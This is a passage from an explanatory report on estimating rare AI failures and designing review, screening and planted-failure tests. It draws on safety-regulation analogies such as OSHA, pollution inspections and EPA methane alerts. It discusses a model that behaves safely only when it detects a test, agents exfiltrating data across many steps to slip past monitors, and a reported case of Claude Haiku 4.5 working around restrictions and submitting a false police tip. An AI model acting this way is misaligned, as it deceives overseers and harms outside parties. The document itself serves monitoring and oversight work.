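Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look as if they might turn harmful. The method discards some of the ordinary ones and duplicates the suspicious ones until there are 50 of each. The suspicious group still has a total weight of 2%, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. If ten of those copies end in harmful answers and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.4%. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

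The task was to estimate the chance that a tiny story-writing model would write a toxic story, about 1 in 80,000. With the best groupings, which used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. When it used the toxicity score throughout, it needed more than twice as many as direct sampling. Averaged over 40 runs, the best versions' estimates came within about 4% of the right answer, but the standard deviation of a single run was about 1.6 times the true probability.

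Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. The table gives the average of five runs and the spread between them. The last column gives the standard error expected from 1,024 direct samples, calculated from the reference rate.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Unsafe copy | Weighted ensemble | Direct sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
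| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble was more accurate than the unsafe copy each time, but for the two more common failures it was no better than direct sampling. The unsafe copy did much worse than the 10-fold to 20-fold saving suggests. Liu and colleagues used fewer prompts and may have tuned the copy less well, so a provider should measure the saving on its own model before relying on it.

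The weighted ensemble also lets a provider reuse old samples after changing its definition of failure. Liu and colleagues did this after broadening their definition of a toxic story. For one prompt, the best versions of the ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate, while reused samples from the unsafe copy underestimated it by 58%.

### Choosing which prompts to test again

A provider with thousands of test prompts can't study each one this closely. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) use a few answers per prompt to decide which prompts to test further. They ran 5,694 prompts on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five answers to each prompt. They trained a classifier to recognize the kinds of prompt that had failed, then used it to rank the prompts that hadn't failed for further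 testing. They checked the ranking against a separate run with 150 answers per prompt.

Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in Qwen's first five answers, 790 failed at least once in the larger run. The top tenth of the trained classifier's ranking contained 25% of those 790, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 19% of such prompts. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed gave much of the same gain without a trained classifier, with 24% in the top tenth for Qwen and 17% for Gemma.

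Three-quarters or more of the hidden failures were therefore outside the top tenth, so a low rank is no evidence that a prompt is safe. Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with a person on 80% of 200 sampled answers. With 150 answers per prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would record at least one failure for 14% of perfectly safe prompts. The method will also usually miss very rare failures, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers has only a 1.5% chance of failing in 150.

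### Why searching for bad inputs isn't enough

Many developers have a team search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this can't rule out catastrophic behaviour, because users may try inputs the team never considered, attackers may search with more resources, and a model may behave well when an input looks like a test.

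A model that only pretends to be safe would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it did so once in a trillion tests, no search would be likely to catch it, yet the model would be far more likely than a safe one to cause a catastrophe. The center therefore wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe without finding an input that triggers the bad behavior.

One proposal is to work out the probability of a rare failure from the network's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of all three is 10^−18. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total.

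The calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The center acknowledges this difficulty and describes a small network for which one of its methods would estimate a 50% probability for something that always happens.

So far the approach works only in simple settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat methods based on a model's activations, and that both beat direct sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports better results for simple networks with random weights. In some cases the error was under 30%, even for probabilities 100 times too small to estimate by direct sampling with similar computing power.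 The center has yet to extend the method to trained networks. The method would also need a detector for catastrophic actions, and a capable model might fool that detector. For a provider today, the argument is mainly a reason not to treat an unsuccessful search for failures as proof of safety.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss, like the failed break-in attempts in the earlier example, has the same cause as a disaster but doesn't cause the same harm. Besides revealing a fault early, near misses can help a provider estimate how often disasters will happen.

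Suppose that every severe failure by the imaginary provider's privileged agents goes through three steps.

| Step | How often | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contacts a system outside its permitted targets | 1 in 1,000 sessions | 100 |
| It gains access | 1 in 100 of those | 1 |
| It causes a severe failure | 9 in 1,000 of those | 0.009 |

Multiplying the three rates gives 9 in 100 million, the rate used earlier for these agents. A simple rule can find every session in the first row, and reviewing them all costs $2,000 a day. In 30 days the provider would find about 30 cases of access and probably no severe failure. It could then rerun those 30 sessions repeatedly, from the moment of access, in an isolated copy of the system. If 27 of 3,000 reruns ended in a severe failure, the estimate of the overall rate would have a standard error of about 27% of its value, or somewhat more because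 the reruns share only 30 starting points. To get the same accuracy by counting real severe failures, the provider would need about 14 of them, which would take more than four years.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) splits rare events in a similar way inside very small language models. The method moves the activations towards a rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. The rare outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

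A session can be a near miss even if nothing visibly went wrong. If the provider replays a harmless session 100 times and two of the replays end badly, the original result was partly luck. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given query produces the harmful behavior) during deployment as a running measure of how close a model is to failing.

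Near misses are misleading when disasters happen in a different way from the near misses. A model that waits until it is likely to succeed may leave no failed attempts to count. Some near misses may also be harmless, for instance if a permission check blocks every attempt of that kind. Reducing their number would then not reduce severe failures.

The share of attempts that succeed can also change when the model does. If a new version makes 50 attempts a day instead of 100, but 10% of them gain access instead of 1%, the number of successful attempts rises from one a day to five. The provider should therefore measure each step again after a change to the model or its safeguards.

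### From test results to real harm

All four testing methods measure how a model responds to particular queries. To estimate failures in use, the provider also has to know how often such queries arrive:

failures a day = sessions a day × share of sessions with such a query × chance of failure on it

If one session in 10 million contains a query on which the model fails 1% of the time, such queries cause an average of one failure per billion sessions. Underestimating either the share of such sessions or the failure probability by a factor of ten makes the estimated failure rate ten times too low.

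Small differences between test queries and real ones can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about making someone feel inferior, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but a provider that tested only the original wording would have seen no danger.

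The tests are also much simpler than an agent's work. They mostly involve single questions or short pieces of text, while a severe failure may take hundreds of steps and depend on what other systems do. Testing agents in a simulator helps only if the simulator is realistic. The statistical guarantees in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which covers drones and self-driving vehicles, hold only if the test set-up is realistic and has the right mix of operating conditions.

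These probabilities don't measure how much harm a failure would do. A judge may give the same label to an insulting answer and to instructions for a weapon, and even the instructions do no damage unless someone uses them. The provider has to estimate severity separately, and any error in that estimate multiplies the error in the probability.

### Moving money on an uncertain estimate

These estimates are too rough to set an exact number of reviews for each stratum, but they can rank strata when the differences are large. If the forecasts for privileged agents and chats were both wrong by a factor of 50, in opposite directions, the true gap between them could be about threefold instead of 8,100-fold, but privileged agents would still come first. Errors of that size could reverse the 90-fold gap between coding sessions and chats, so the provider shouldn't move much money because of it.

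An experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* supports acting mainly on large differences. The researchers used forecasts to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

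A stratum should keep some of its monitoring budget even when its estimated failure rate is zero. If 1,000 test runs produce no failure, the provider should plan with the upper bound from the rule of three, 0.3%, as well as with its best guess. Parulekar and Liu found that the best estimation method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When underestimates were much more harmful than overestimates, a method that tended to overestimate could do better than a more accurate one. For failures that cost $100 million, a provider has good reason to prefer overestimates.

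The provider can also use test results to decide what to look for in live traffic. Suppose tests suggest that agents with both payment access and a new browser tool fail severely once in a million sessions, and the provider sees 1,000 such sessions a day. If the expected harm is $100 per session, compared with $9 for the average privileged-agent session, searching for that combination would be a better use of reviews than sampling privileged agents at random. These sessions would still rank below the privileged-agent flags in the previous section, which had an expected harm of $8,200 each.

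But if the estimate were 50 times too high, the expected harm per session would be only $2, and a $20 review would be a waste. Reading all 1,000 sessions would take the provider's whole daily budget, so it should first review a small share of them and pay for more tests of the combination. In the meantime, it could require a person to approve those agents' payments. If the tests reveal the cause, the provider can fix it and move the reviewers back to other sessions.

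## Keeping some review random and testing the screen

As a provider shifts reviews towards the sessions it considers riskiest, it learns less about the others. If its idea of risk is wrong or out of date, it may never discover the mistake from its own records.

### How targeting can mislead a provider

Suppose two of the imaginary provider's products each have a minor failure in one session in 1,000. The provider expects more trouble from the first product, so it spends 900 reviews a day on that one and 100 on the second. In a month, reviewers find about 27 failures in the first and three in the second. If the provider then divides its reviews in proportion to the failures found, it keeps the same split, and the records seem to justify it. Comparing failures per review would expose the error, because the rate is about one in 1,000 for both products. But the provider couldn't make that comparison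 if it had not reviewed the second product at all.

Retraining can preserve a screen's mistakes in a similar way. If reviewers read only flagged sessions and the provider trains the next screen on their verdicts, failures that the old screen missed never appear in the new screen's training data.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a similar problem. It tends to inspect workplaces with high past injury rates, but The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) points out that these may not be the most hazardous today. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* adds that this approach leads inspectors to many firms that comply fully. It also misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards haven't yet badly hurt anyone.

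For several years, OSHA's inspection lists included some workplaces that reported very few injuries or didn't answer its survey. This partly guarded against under-reporting. An AI provider could likewise check products with suspiciously few flags.

Risk scores also go out of date. If the number of flags falls while the failure rate in random reviews stays the same, the screen has probably become worse at recognising failures. Scores can stay accurate for years where conditions change slowly. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that chose some inspections by lottery. The models they trained on data from 2001 to 2006 chose workplaces for 2007 to 2010 about as well as models trained on the whole period. A provider that releases a new model every few months can't count on its scores lasting that long.

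People who know how a provider targets its reviews can move to areas it doesn't watch. One sign would be an unusual number of sessions scoring just below the screen's threshold. Johnson and colleagues looked for this pattern in reported injury rates. A workplace just above OSHA's cut-off was 31 percentage points more likely to get an inspection that year or the next than one just below it, so employers had a reason to report slightly fewer injuries. The researchers found no cluster just below the cut-off, perhaps because the cut-off usually changed each year and depended on injuries from two years earlier.

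The higher risk of inspection didn't make workplaces safer either. Among workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, those just above the cut-off had about as many injuries the following year as those just below it. OSHA didn't tell employers that they were on its list until an inspector arrived, so they had little reason to react. Keeping the rule hard to predict probably prevented employers from gaming it, but it also removed the deterrent effect. A silent screen has the same trade-off, while a screen that blocks requests lets users find its threshold by trial and error.

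### What random and targeted inspections achieved

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to test how much random inspections reduce pollution. They doubled the inspection rate at some industrial plants, choosing the extra inspections at random. According to their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, the groups with and without extra inspections each had 480 plants, and a survey at the end measured their pollution independently. Without extra inspections, 61% of readings were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that by 3.7 percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. They had no measurable effect on the share of readings above twice the limit, so most of the improvement probably came from plants that were already close to complying.

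When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year but visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

Some of what the regulator knew wasn't in its files. Among plants without extra inspections, those the survey found emitting at least five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections over the next year than plants within the limit, against an average of 1.39. The regulator never saw the survey results, and its own earlier readings didn't explain the difference. Inspectors may have relied on complaints or on what they had noticed during visits. An AI provider's reviewers may notice similar clues that no score includes, so it makes sense to let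 them choose some of the sessions they review.

A regulator with poor information may still do better to concentrate its inspections than to spread them more evenly. In simulations of 900 plants, Duflo and colleagues found that the less pollution the regulator could observe, the more its best plan concentrated on the plants that looked dirtiest. With better information, it could spread inspections more widely and reach plants that could cut pollution cheaply. But the simulated regulator knew how unreliable its information was, whereas an AI provider usually doesn't know how unreliable its scores are unless it tests them.

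Random inspection looks better in OSHA's lottery, but the lottery drew only from workplaces with high injury rates. Each year the agency listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates, and then the 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces from it at random. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

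The main analysis the researchers had specified in advance gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, with a p-value of 0.07. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, considers this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The 9% estimate is higher partly because it accounts for later inspections of workplaces the lottery hadn't selected, about a quarter of which OSHA inspected within three years.

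Because the lottery left similar workplaces uninspected, the researchers could also estimate where inspections prevented the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where models predicted that inspections would reduce injuries the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. So an AI provider that doesn't know how much harm each review prevents may lose little by ranking sessions by expected harm.

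The provider could also run its own lottery. In the earlier ranking example, it had capacity to review only 395 of 903 flags from coding sessions. If it chose those 395 at random, it could later compare the accounts whose flags it reviewed to the other flagged accounts and learn whether the reviews had prevented further failures.

Inspections can also change the records that people use to judge them. ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* describes an earlier study of random inspections in California, where a 1993 mandate requires some inspections to be random. Companies tend to keep more complete injury logs after an inspection, so the study used workers' compensation claims and other independent data. According to The Regulatory Review, it found 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. An AI provider may likewise record more failures in a product because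 it has started paying attention to it. It should judge its monitoring by data collected independently of that monitoring, such as refunds or confirmed losses.

A regulator can also base inspections and penalties on past violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency inspects violators of its air pollution rules more often than compliant plants, and high-priority violators most often. Fines rise in the same order. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a model of plants' decisions to estimate that, without this targeting, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage from increasing.

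The model uses 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants. In an earlier version of the paper, Blundell and colleagues explain that they could vary the fines in their simulations but not the inspection policy. The results are therefore more direct evidence for escalating penalties than for escalating inspections. Making the fines rise even faster would have had only a small effect.

An AI provider could apply escalation to accounts by reviewing more of an account's sessions after a confirmed violation, then restricting access if the violations continue. This could deter a user who wants to keep the account, but escalation can't start until someone detects the first violation.

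### How many random reviews to keep

Random reviews are mainly useful for finding faults that the provider didn't expect, so it can choose the number of reviews according to the faults it wants to find. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault within D days, if the fault affects a share p of sessions and reviewers recognise it, the provider needs about

random reviews a day = 3 / (p × D)

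| Sessions affected | Time allowed | Random reviews a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 days | 43 | $860 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 100 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 days | 429 | $8,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 days | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 30 days | 100,000 | $2 million |

When its screen wrongly flags only 1 in 25,000 harmless sessions, the imaginary provider has 91 reviews a day left for random sampling, or 2,730 in 30 days. If none of these reviews finds a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 910 sessions by the rule of three, or 11,000 failures a day. The provider's minor failures occur 10,000 times a day, and a month of random reviews would miss all of them about 7% of the time.

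The random share reduces coverage of expected harm more when the screen produces more flags than reviewers can read. But if the provider has ranked the flags by expected harm, it can give up the least valuable reviews. In the ranking example, those are reviews of coding flags, which have an expected harm of about $120 each. Replacing 91 of them (18% of the 500 daily reviews) with random reviews would leave $11,000 of expected harm unreviewed each day, only about 1% of the roughly $900,000 that the 500 reviews would otherwise cover. If the provider reduced every kind of flagged review by 18% instead, it would lose 18% of the coverage.

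Finding one common fault early could pay for the random reviews. Suppose complaints would reveal the earlier bug, which costs $100,000 a day, after 30 days. With 91 random reviews a day, the provider would find it after about ten days on average and prevent about $2 million of harm. The random share would pay for itself if such bugs appeared more than about twice a year, even if each random review displaced a coding flag whose review would have prevented all of its expected harm.

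The provider can draw more of its random reviews from some kinds of traffic than from others. Privileged agents account for 1% of sessions, so a uniform draw would include only about 27 of their sessions a month. If the provider reserved half of its random reviews for them, it would read 1,365. If none of those showed a failure, the upper bound would be about 220 failures a day among privileged agents, instead of about 11,000 from 27 reviews. The provider would still find common faults elsewhere with the other half, but more slowly.

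The provider can't use random review to find out whether its screen catches serious failures. If the screen catches nine of the ten that happen each day, the tenth is among nearly 10 million unflagged sessions. With 91 random reviews a day, reviewers would find one of these missed failures about every 300 years.

### Planting known failures

With planted failures, the provider doesn't have to wait, because it knows how many there are and where it put them. If it plants 300 and the screen flags them all, the provider can be 95% confident that the screen catches at least 99% of failures like those planted. If the screen flags 270, the provider can conclude that that rate is roughly between 86% and 93%.

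Screening 300 planted failures costs 30 cents. Having people review the 270 that the screen flags would cost $5,400, or $180 a day over a month, but would also show whether reviewers recognise them as failures.

Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or whether a session came from the screen or from a random draw. In the Gujarat experiment, too, the officials who decided what to do after an inspection didn't know which group the factory was in, and they treated similar findings alike in both groups. The provider also needs a separate list of planted failures so that it can remove them before anyone counts failures or closes an account.

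Planted failures can affect reviewers even if they can't tell which ones are planted. The imaginary provider's reviewers normally see nine serious failures a day, and the test would add another nine. More frequent failures may keep reviewers alert, which is useful, but may also make their success rate higher during the test than in an ordinary month.

The 300 also have to be different enough to count as separate tests. Suppose the provider writes ten scripts and rewords each 30 times. If the screen either flags every version of a script or misses every version, the 300 amount to only ten tests. Passing all ten supports a catch rate of at least 74%, not 99%.

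### When planted failures are unrealistic

Suppose half of real failures are obvious and half are subtle, and the screen catches 99% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. It then catches about 80% of real failures overall. If nine in ten planted failures are obvious, the test will show a catch rate of about 95%. The provider will think the screen misses one failure in 20 when it misses one in five.

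The provider can correct for this by measuring the catch rate for each kind of failure separately, then weighting the rates by how common each kind is in real traffic. But it may not know the real mix, because its records probably contain too many obvious failures, which are easier to notice. In that case, it can at least report the lowest catch rate along with the average.

The bias can also go the other way. Planted failures written by attackers who know the screen well may be much harder to catch than most real ones. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but its catch rate shouldn't go into an estimate of ordinary failures.

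A screen may also flag a planted session because it looks artificial. For example, the session might use made-up company names, or its tools might respond more neatly than real ones do. To check for this, the provider can create harmless sessions the same way and screen them. If the screen flags 5% of those, compared with 1 in 25,000 ordinary harmless sessions, it is probably flagging sessions because they look artificial.

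Real incidents make the most realistic planted failures, and the provider can change details such as names and file types to create new versions. But real incidents are few, and they include only failures that someone noticed. Anthropic tested its new monitors on three break-ins, and they missed one. If the three were independent tests, that result would fit a catch rate from about 14% to 98%.

### Blind tests with gas

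Methane researchers face the same problem in measuring how many leaks an instrument misses. In a blind controlled release, one team releases gas at a measured rate while another tries to detect it without knowing the rate. Repeating this at different rates shows how the chance of detection changes with leak size.

Sherwin and colleagues used 234 controlled releases to correct their aerial surveys for missed leaks. If an aircraft detects half of the test releases of a certain size, each real leak it detects of that size should count as two. This is the same principle as weighting a reviewed session by the inverse of its chance of review. An AI provider could use planted failures in the same way. If its screen catches 60% of planted failures of some kind and finds 30 real ones in a month, the best estimate is that 50 occurred.

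The correction becomes unreliable when the chance of detection is low, because the weights become very large. If an aircraft detects none of the releases of a certain size, the correction has no detections to scale up.

Planted failures should therefore vary in difficulty, as the releases vary in size. An agent might copy a customer's files to an outside server in one obvious step, or spread the same theft over 50 ordinary-looking steps. Testing several versions would show roughly how difficult a failure must be before the screen misses it.

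Controlled releases can be unrealistic too. A test with only outdoor releases would overstate the share of leaks that an aircraft could find in a place like British Columbia, where many leaks are inside buildings.

### When to move reviews

The provider should respond to findings according to how surprising they are. In a month of 2,730 random reviews, it should expect about three minor failures, so finding three is no reason to change anything. Eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of months, and would justify looking for a new fault. A single serious failure would be even more surprising, because if these occur in one session in a million, a month's random sample has only a 0.3% chance of including one. If the provider finds one, it should immediately search for similar sessions and check whether the screen had flagged the session containing the failure.

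Finding nothing is usually weaker evidence, especially about rare failures. The provider can gradually reduce reviews of a new kind of agent as clean results accumulate, but should do so more slowly if the agent could cause a lot of harm.

If tests with planted failures show that the catch rate has dropped, the provider should spend money on fixing the screen before adding reviewers, because reviewers can't find failures in sessions they never receive. Until the screen works again, the provider could run a stronger model on all sessions of the affected type or limit what agents can do in them.

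After repairing the screen, the provider needs to test it on new planted failures. If the provider trains the screen on the failures it missed, the screen may learn to recognise those examples without getting better at catching similar ones. The provider can set some planted failures aside from the beginning and never use them for training.

Extra scrutiny of an account or product also needs a condition for when it ends. In the US air pollution programme, a plant has to resolve its outstanding violations before it can leave high-priority status. An AI provider could keep reviewing more sessions until it has fixed the cause and the repair has passed a test. If the extra scrutiny ended after a fixed period, an abusive user could wait for it to end.

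If the provider needs more reviews for a known problem during an incident, it should take them from the lowest-ranked flags before it takes any from the random sample. A second fault could begin while staff are busy with the first, and the random reviews could catch it.

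## Outside reports and the speed of response

Detecting a failure prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and the people who notice it first often can't fix it. A satellite company may detect a methane leak at a site it can't enter, and a user may see a model's mistake before the provider does. Methane regulators have tried several ways to get leaks repaired when outsiders report them.

### How the US Super Emitter Program works

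The 2024 US methane rule created the Super Emitter Program, in which outside organisations look for very large releases and EPA passes their findings to operators. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* and *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the steps.

1. An organisation applies for certification. It must use a satellite, aircraft or vehicle method that EPA has approved, and document how it checks its data. Community groups can apply, but the rule gives them no money.

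2. If the organisation measures a release of at least 100 kg of methane an hour at or near an oil or gas facility, it has 15 days to tell EPA. It reports the location, the estimated rate and the uncertainty, and it names the owner of any facility within 50 metres if it can.

3. EPA checks the report, sends it to the owner or operator, and publishes it without the company's name.

4. The operator must start investigating within five days of the notice and report its findings within 15. Even a company with no regulated equipment has to reply.

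5. EPA publishes the reply and confirms which company was responsible. If no reply arrives, it intends to publish the name it reasonably believes is correct.

These deadlines allow 30 days between detection and the operator's report, plus the time EPA takes for its check. A leak of 100 kg an hour emits 72 tonnes in 30 days. The operator must repair the leak only if certain EPA standards cover it.

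According to EPA's *Super Emitter Form Logic*, the agency looks for about 98% certainty that a release exceeds 100 kg an hour. This spares operators from false notices but raises the threshold in practice. If a measurement has a standard error of 30%, only readings above about 260 kg an hour pass.

### What came of the notices

The programme started slowly. Marsh (2024) reported in *EPA’s Super Emitter Program* that by October 2024, five months after the rule took effect, nobody had applied for certification and EPA had sent no notices. The first certified organisation was Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that tracks methane plumes. It surveyed the area around Bakersfield, California, by air on 9 and 10 January 2025 and reported seven releases, according to *Don’t Let Third Parties Call Out Your Super Emitters*, a page by Qube, which sells methane monitors.

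In July 2025, EPA paused the programme until 22 January 2027, saying that it had received "relatively few" reports (EPA, 2025). The reports did not name the owners, so EPA staff had to identify them, which took a lot of time and risked blaming the wrong company. EPA expected far more reports once it approved cheaper methods such as satellites, and feared that its notices would then arrive too late to be useful.

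A backlog like the one EPA feared could grow quickly. Suppose staff can identify the owners for 10 reports a week, but 15 reports arrive. After 10 weeks, 50 reports are waiting and a new one waits five weeks, so better detection has slowed the response to new reports. EPA could have required notifiers to name the owner, or dealt with the largest releases first.

EPA also objected that the rule gave it too little discretion. On 21 January 2025, a renewable fuel refinery in Bakersfield received a notice, although EPA had not meant the programme to cover that kind of plant. The agency thought emissions from such plants were probably due to short-term process conditions. But the rule required it to forward any report that was complete and not clearly inaccurate, even if the site had already received a notice about the same release, so in effect EPA could not prioritise among valid reports.

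Critics of the pause replied that EPA had no data showing the programme was unworkable and that the agency was relying on speculation and isolated incidents. They also argued that the delay would increase pollution and deprive Native American tribes of information about large leaks. EPA (2025) kept the pause in a final rule that December, citing its experience of running the programme. It said it lacked the data to estimate how the pause would affect emissions. The programme therefore stopped before it had produced good evidence on whether its notices reduce emissions.

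### The proposal to end the programme

On 27 October 2026, EPA proposed to rescind the entire programme, including the requirement that states adopt their own versions. It cited legal concerns, questioned whether the programme was necessary, and argued that operators already have other ways to get timely information about large releases.

The proposal isn't final. EPA held hearings on 16 and 17 November and has since extended the comment deadline from 16 to 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). The pause ends five weeks after the new deadline, so the programme should restart in January unless EPA first completes the repeal or extends the pause.

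Environmental groups oppose the wider changes to the methane rule. Before the formal proposal, Environmental Defense Fund's *Statement* called the expected changes a "free pass to corporations to pollute our air". *Moms Blast EPA’s Latest Attack on Methane Protections* (Opatik, 2026) describes how members of the campaign group Moms Clean Air Force testified against the changes at the November hearing.

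The evidence on whether operators already find their large leaks is mixed at best. Wilde and colleagues found in British Columbia that camera surveys can miss many of them, so operators that rely on such surveys would benefit from outside reports. Operators that already pay for regular flights would learn less from these reports, although an outsider might still fly over on a day when they didn't.

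EPA also defended the pause by pointing out that anyone can still send it information about a release at any time, but a voluntary report doesn't oblige the operator to investigate or reply.

### Alerts that nobody has to answer

The UN Environment Programme runs a large-scale voluntary system, the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). It looks for large plumes in satellite data, traces them to their sources and alerts governments and companies, but it cannot make them respond. According to the agency's *An Eye on Methane 2025*, only 12% of alerts received a response, up from 1% a year earlier.

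A response doesn't necessarily lead to a repair, either. By then MARS had sent more than 3,500 alerts but had documented only 25 cases in which someone reduced the emissions. These figures understate the system's effectiveness, because one source can cause many alerts and some operators may fix leaks without telling the UN. But they suggest that slow or missing responses now limit MARS more than a shortage of detections does.

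An alert system prevents emissions only if it detects a leak and someone acts on the alert. If satellites detected 60% of large leaks and operators acted on 12% of alerts, 7.2% of large leaks would lead to action. Raising detection to 70% would increase this to 8.4%, while raising the share of alerts acted on to 22% would increase it to 13.2%.

The European Union relies on legal duties instead. Its 2024 methane regulation generally requires operators to attempt a repair within five days of detecting a leak and to complete it within 30. They must also notify the authorities within 48 hours if they vent gas because of an emergency or malfunction. The regulation also required the European Commission to set up a global monitoring tool for super-emitters and a system for alerting the countries concerned. The commission can't order repairs outside the EU, so those alerts may have the same weakness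 as MARS.

### Who reports AI failures

An AI provider can receive reports from users, researchers and third parties affected by someone else's agent. Users can often show exactly what the model wrote. Researchers look for weaknesses on purpose, so they can usually explain how to reproduce them. Third parties may see serious consequences that don't appear in the transcript, but they may not know that a model was involved or which company runs it.

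User reports are a cheap way to find failures that users can recognise. Suppose users report 1% of the imaginary provider's 10,000 daily minor failures and send an equal number of mistaken complaints. Reviewing all 200 reports costs $4,000 a day and finds 100 real failures. For the same money, reviewers could read 200 random sessions a day and find about one minor failure every five days.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the failure rate because people report more after a news story and less if the reporting form is hard to find. Reports are also unlikely to reveal misuse, since a user who wants help with a crime won't complain when the model provides it.

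Outside reports can still reveal a fault that internal tests missed. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the excessively flattering GPT-4o update looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. User feedback in the first few days helped the company recognise the problem. A report about another company's model can also prompt a search, as when Anthropic looked for break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure.

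### Using reports to measure what monitoring missed

A provider can check whether its own monitoring had already caught each failure that outsiders report. If users report 40 serious failures in a month and monitoring had already found 34 of them, its estimated catch rate is 34/40, or 85%. If monitoring found 255 serious failures in total, then

estimated number of failures = 255 / 0.85 = 300

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and then check what share of a later catch is marked.

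The method assumes that monitoring is as likely to find the failures users report as the ones they don't. In practice, monitoring and users may both find mostly obvious failures. The earlier screen, for example, catches 99% of obvious failures and 60% of subtle ones. If there are 150 of each, and users report 25% of the obvious failures and 2% of the subtle ones, monitoring will already have found about 96% of the reported failures. But it will have found only about 80% of all failures, and the method would estimate a total of about 248 instead of 300.

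The result is therefore probably an upper limit on the catch rate, unless outsiders are good at finding what the provider's monitoring misses. The six failures that only users noticed may be more useful than the estimate. If four of them involved the same tool, for example, the provider would know to examine that tool next.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed this kind of failure along with other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of those cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

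Claude's false tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic said the actions had minimal overall impact. But the company took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had the tip long before Anthropic told them about it, but a false tip from a model can look much like one from a person. Anthropic was better placed to know where the tip came from, but it hadn't noticed what the model had done. A provider could help outsiders trace such messages and report problems by attaching a contact address and a run number to whatever its agents send to outside websites. The provider's software should add these automatically, because an agent that works around restrictions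 might leave them out.

This tip went to spam, so telling the police sooner would probably have prevented little harm. If detectives had pursued it, they might have done much of the wasted work in the first few days. In that case, telling the police the same day could have prevented most of the harm, but telling them after one month instead of two would have prevented almost none of it.

Speed also matters because the same fault might cause more harm. If Anthropic had investigated the tip in July, it could have suspended internet access about two months earlier, which would have protected other websites from its evaluations even if it made no difference to the police.

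### What legal deadlines require

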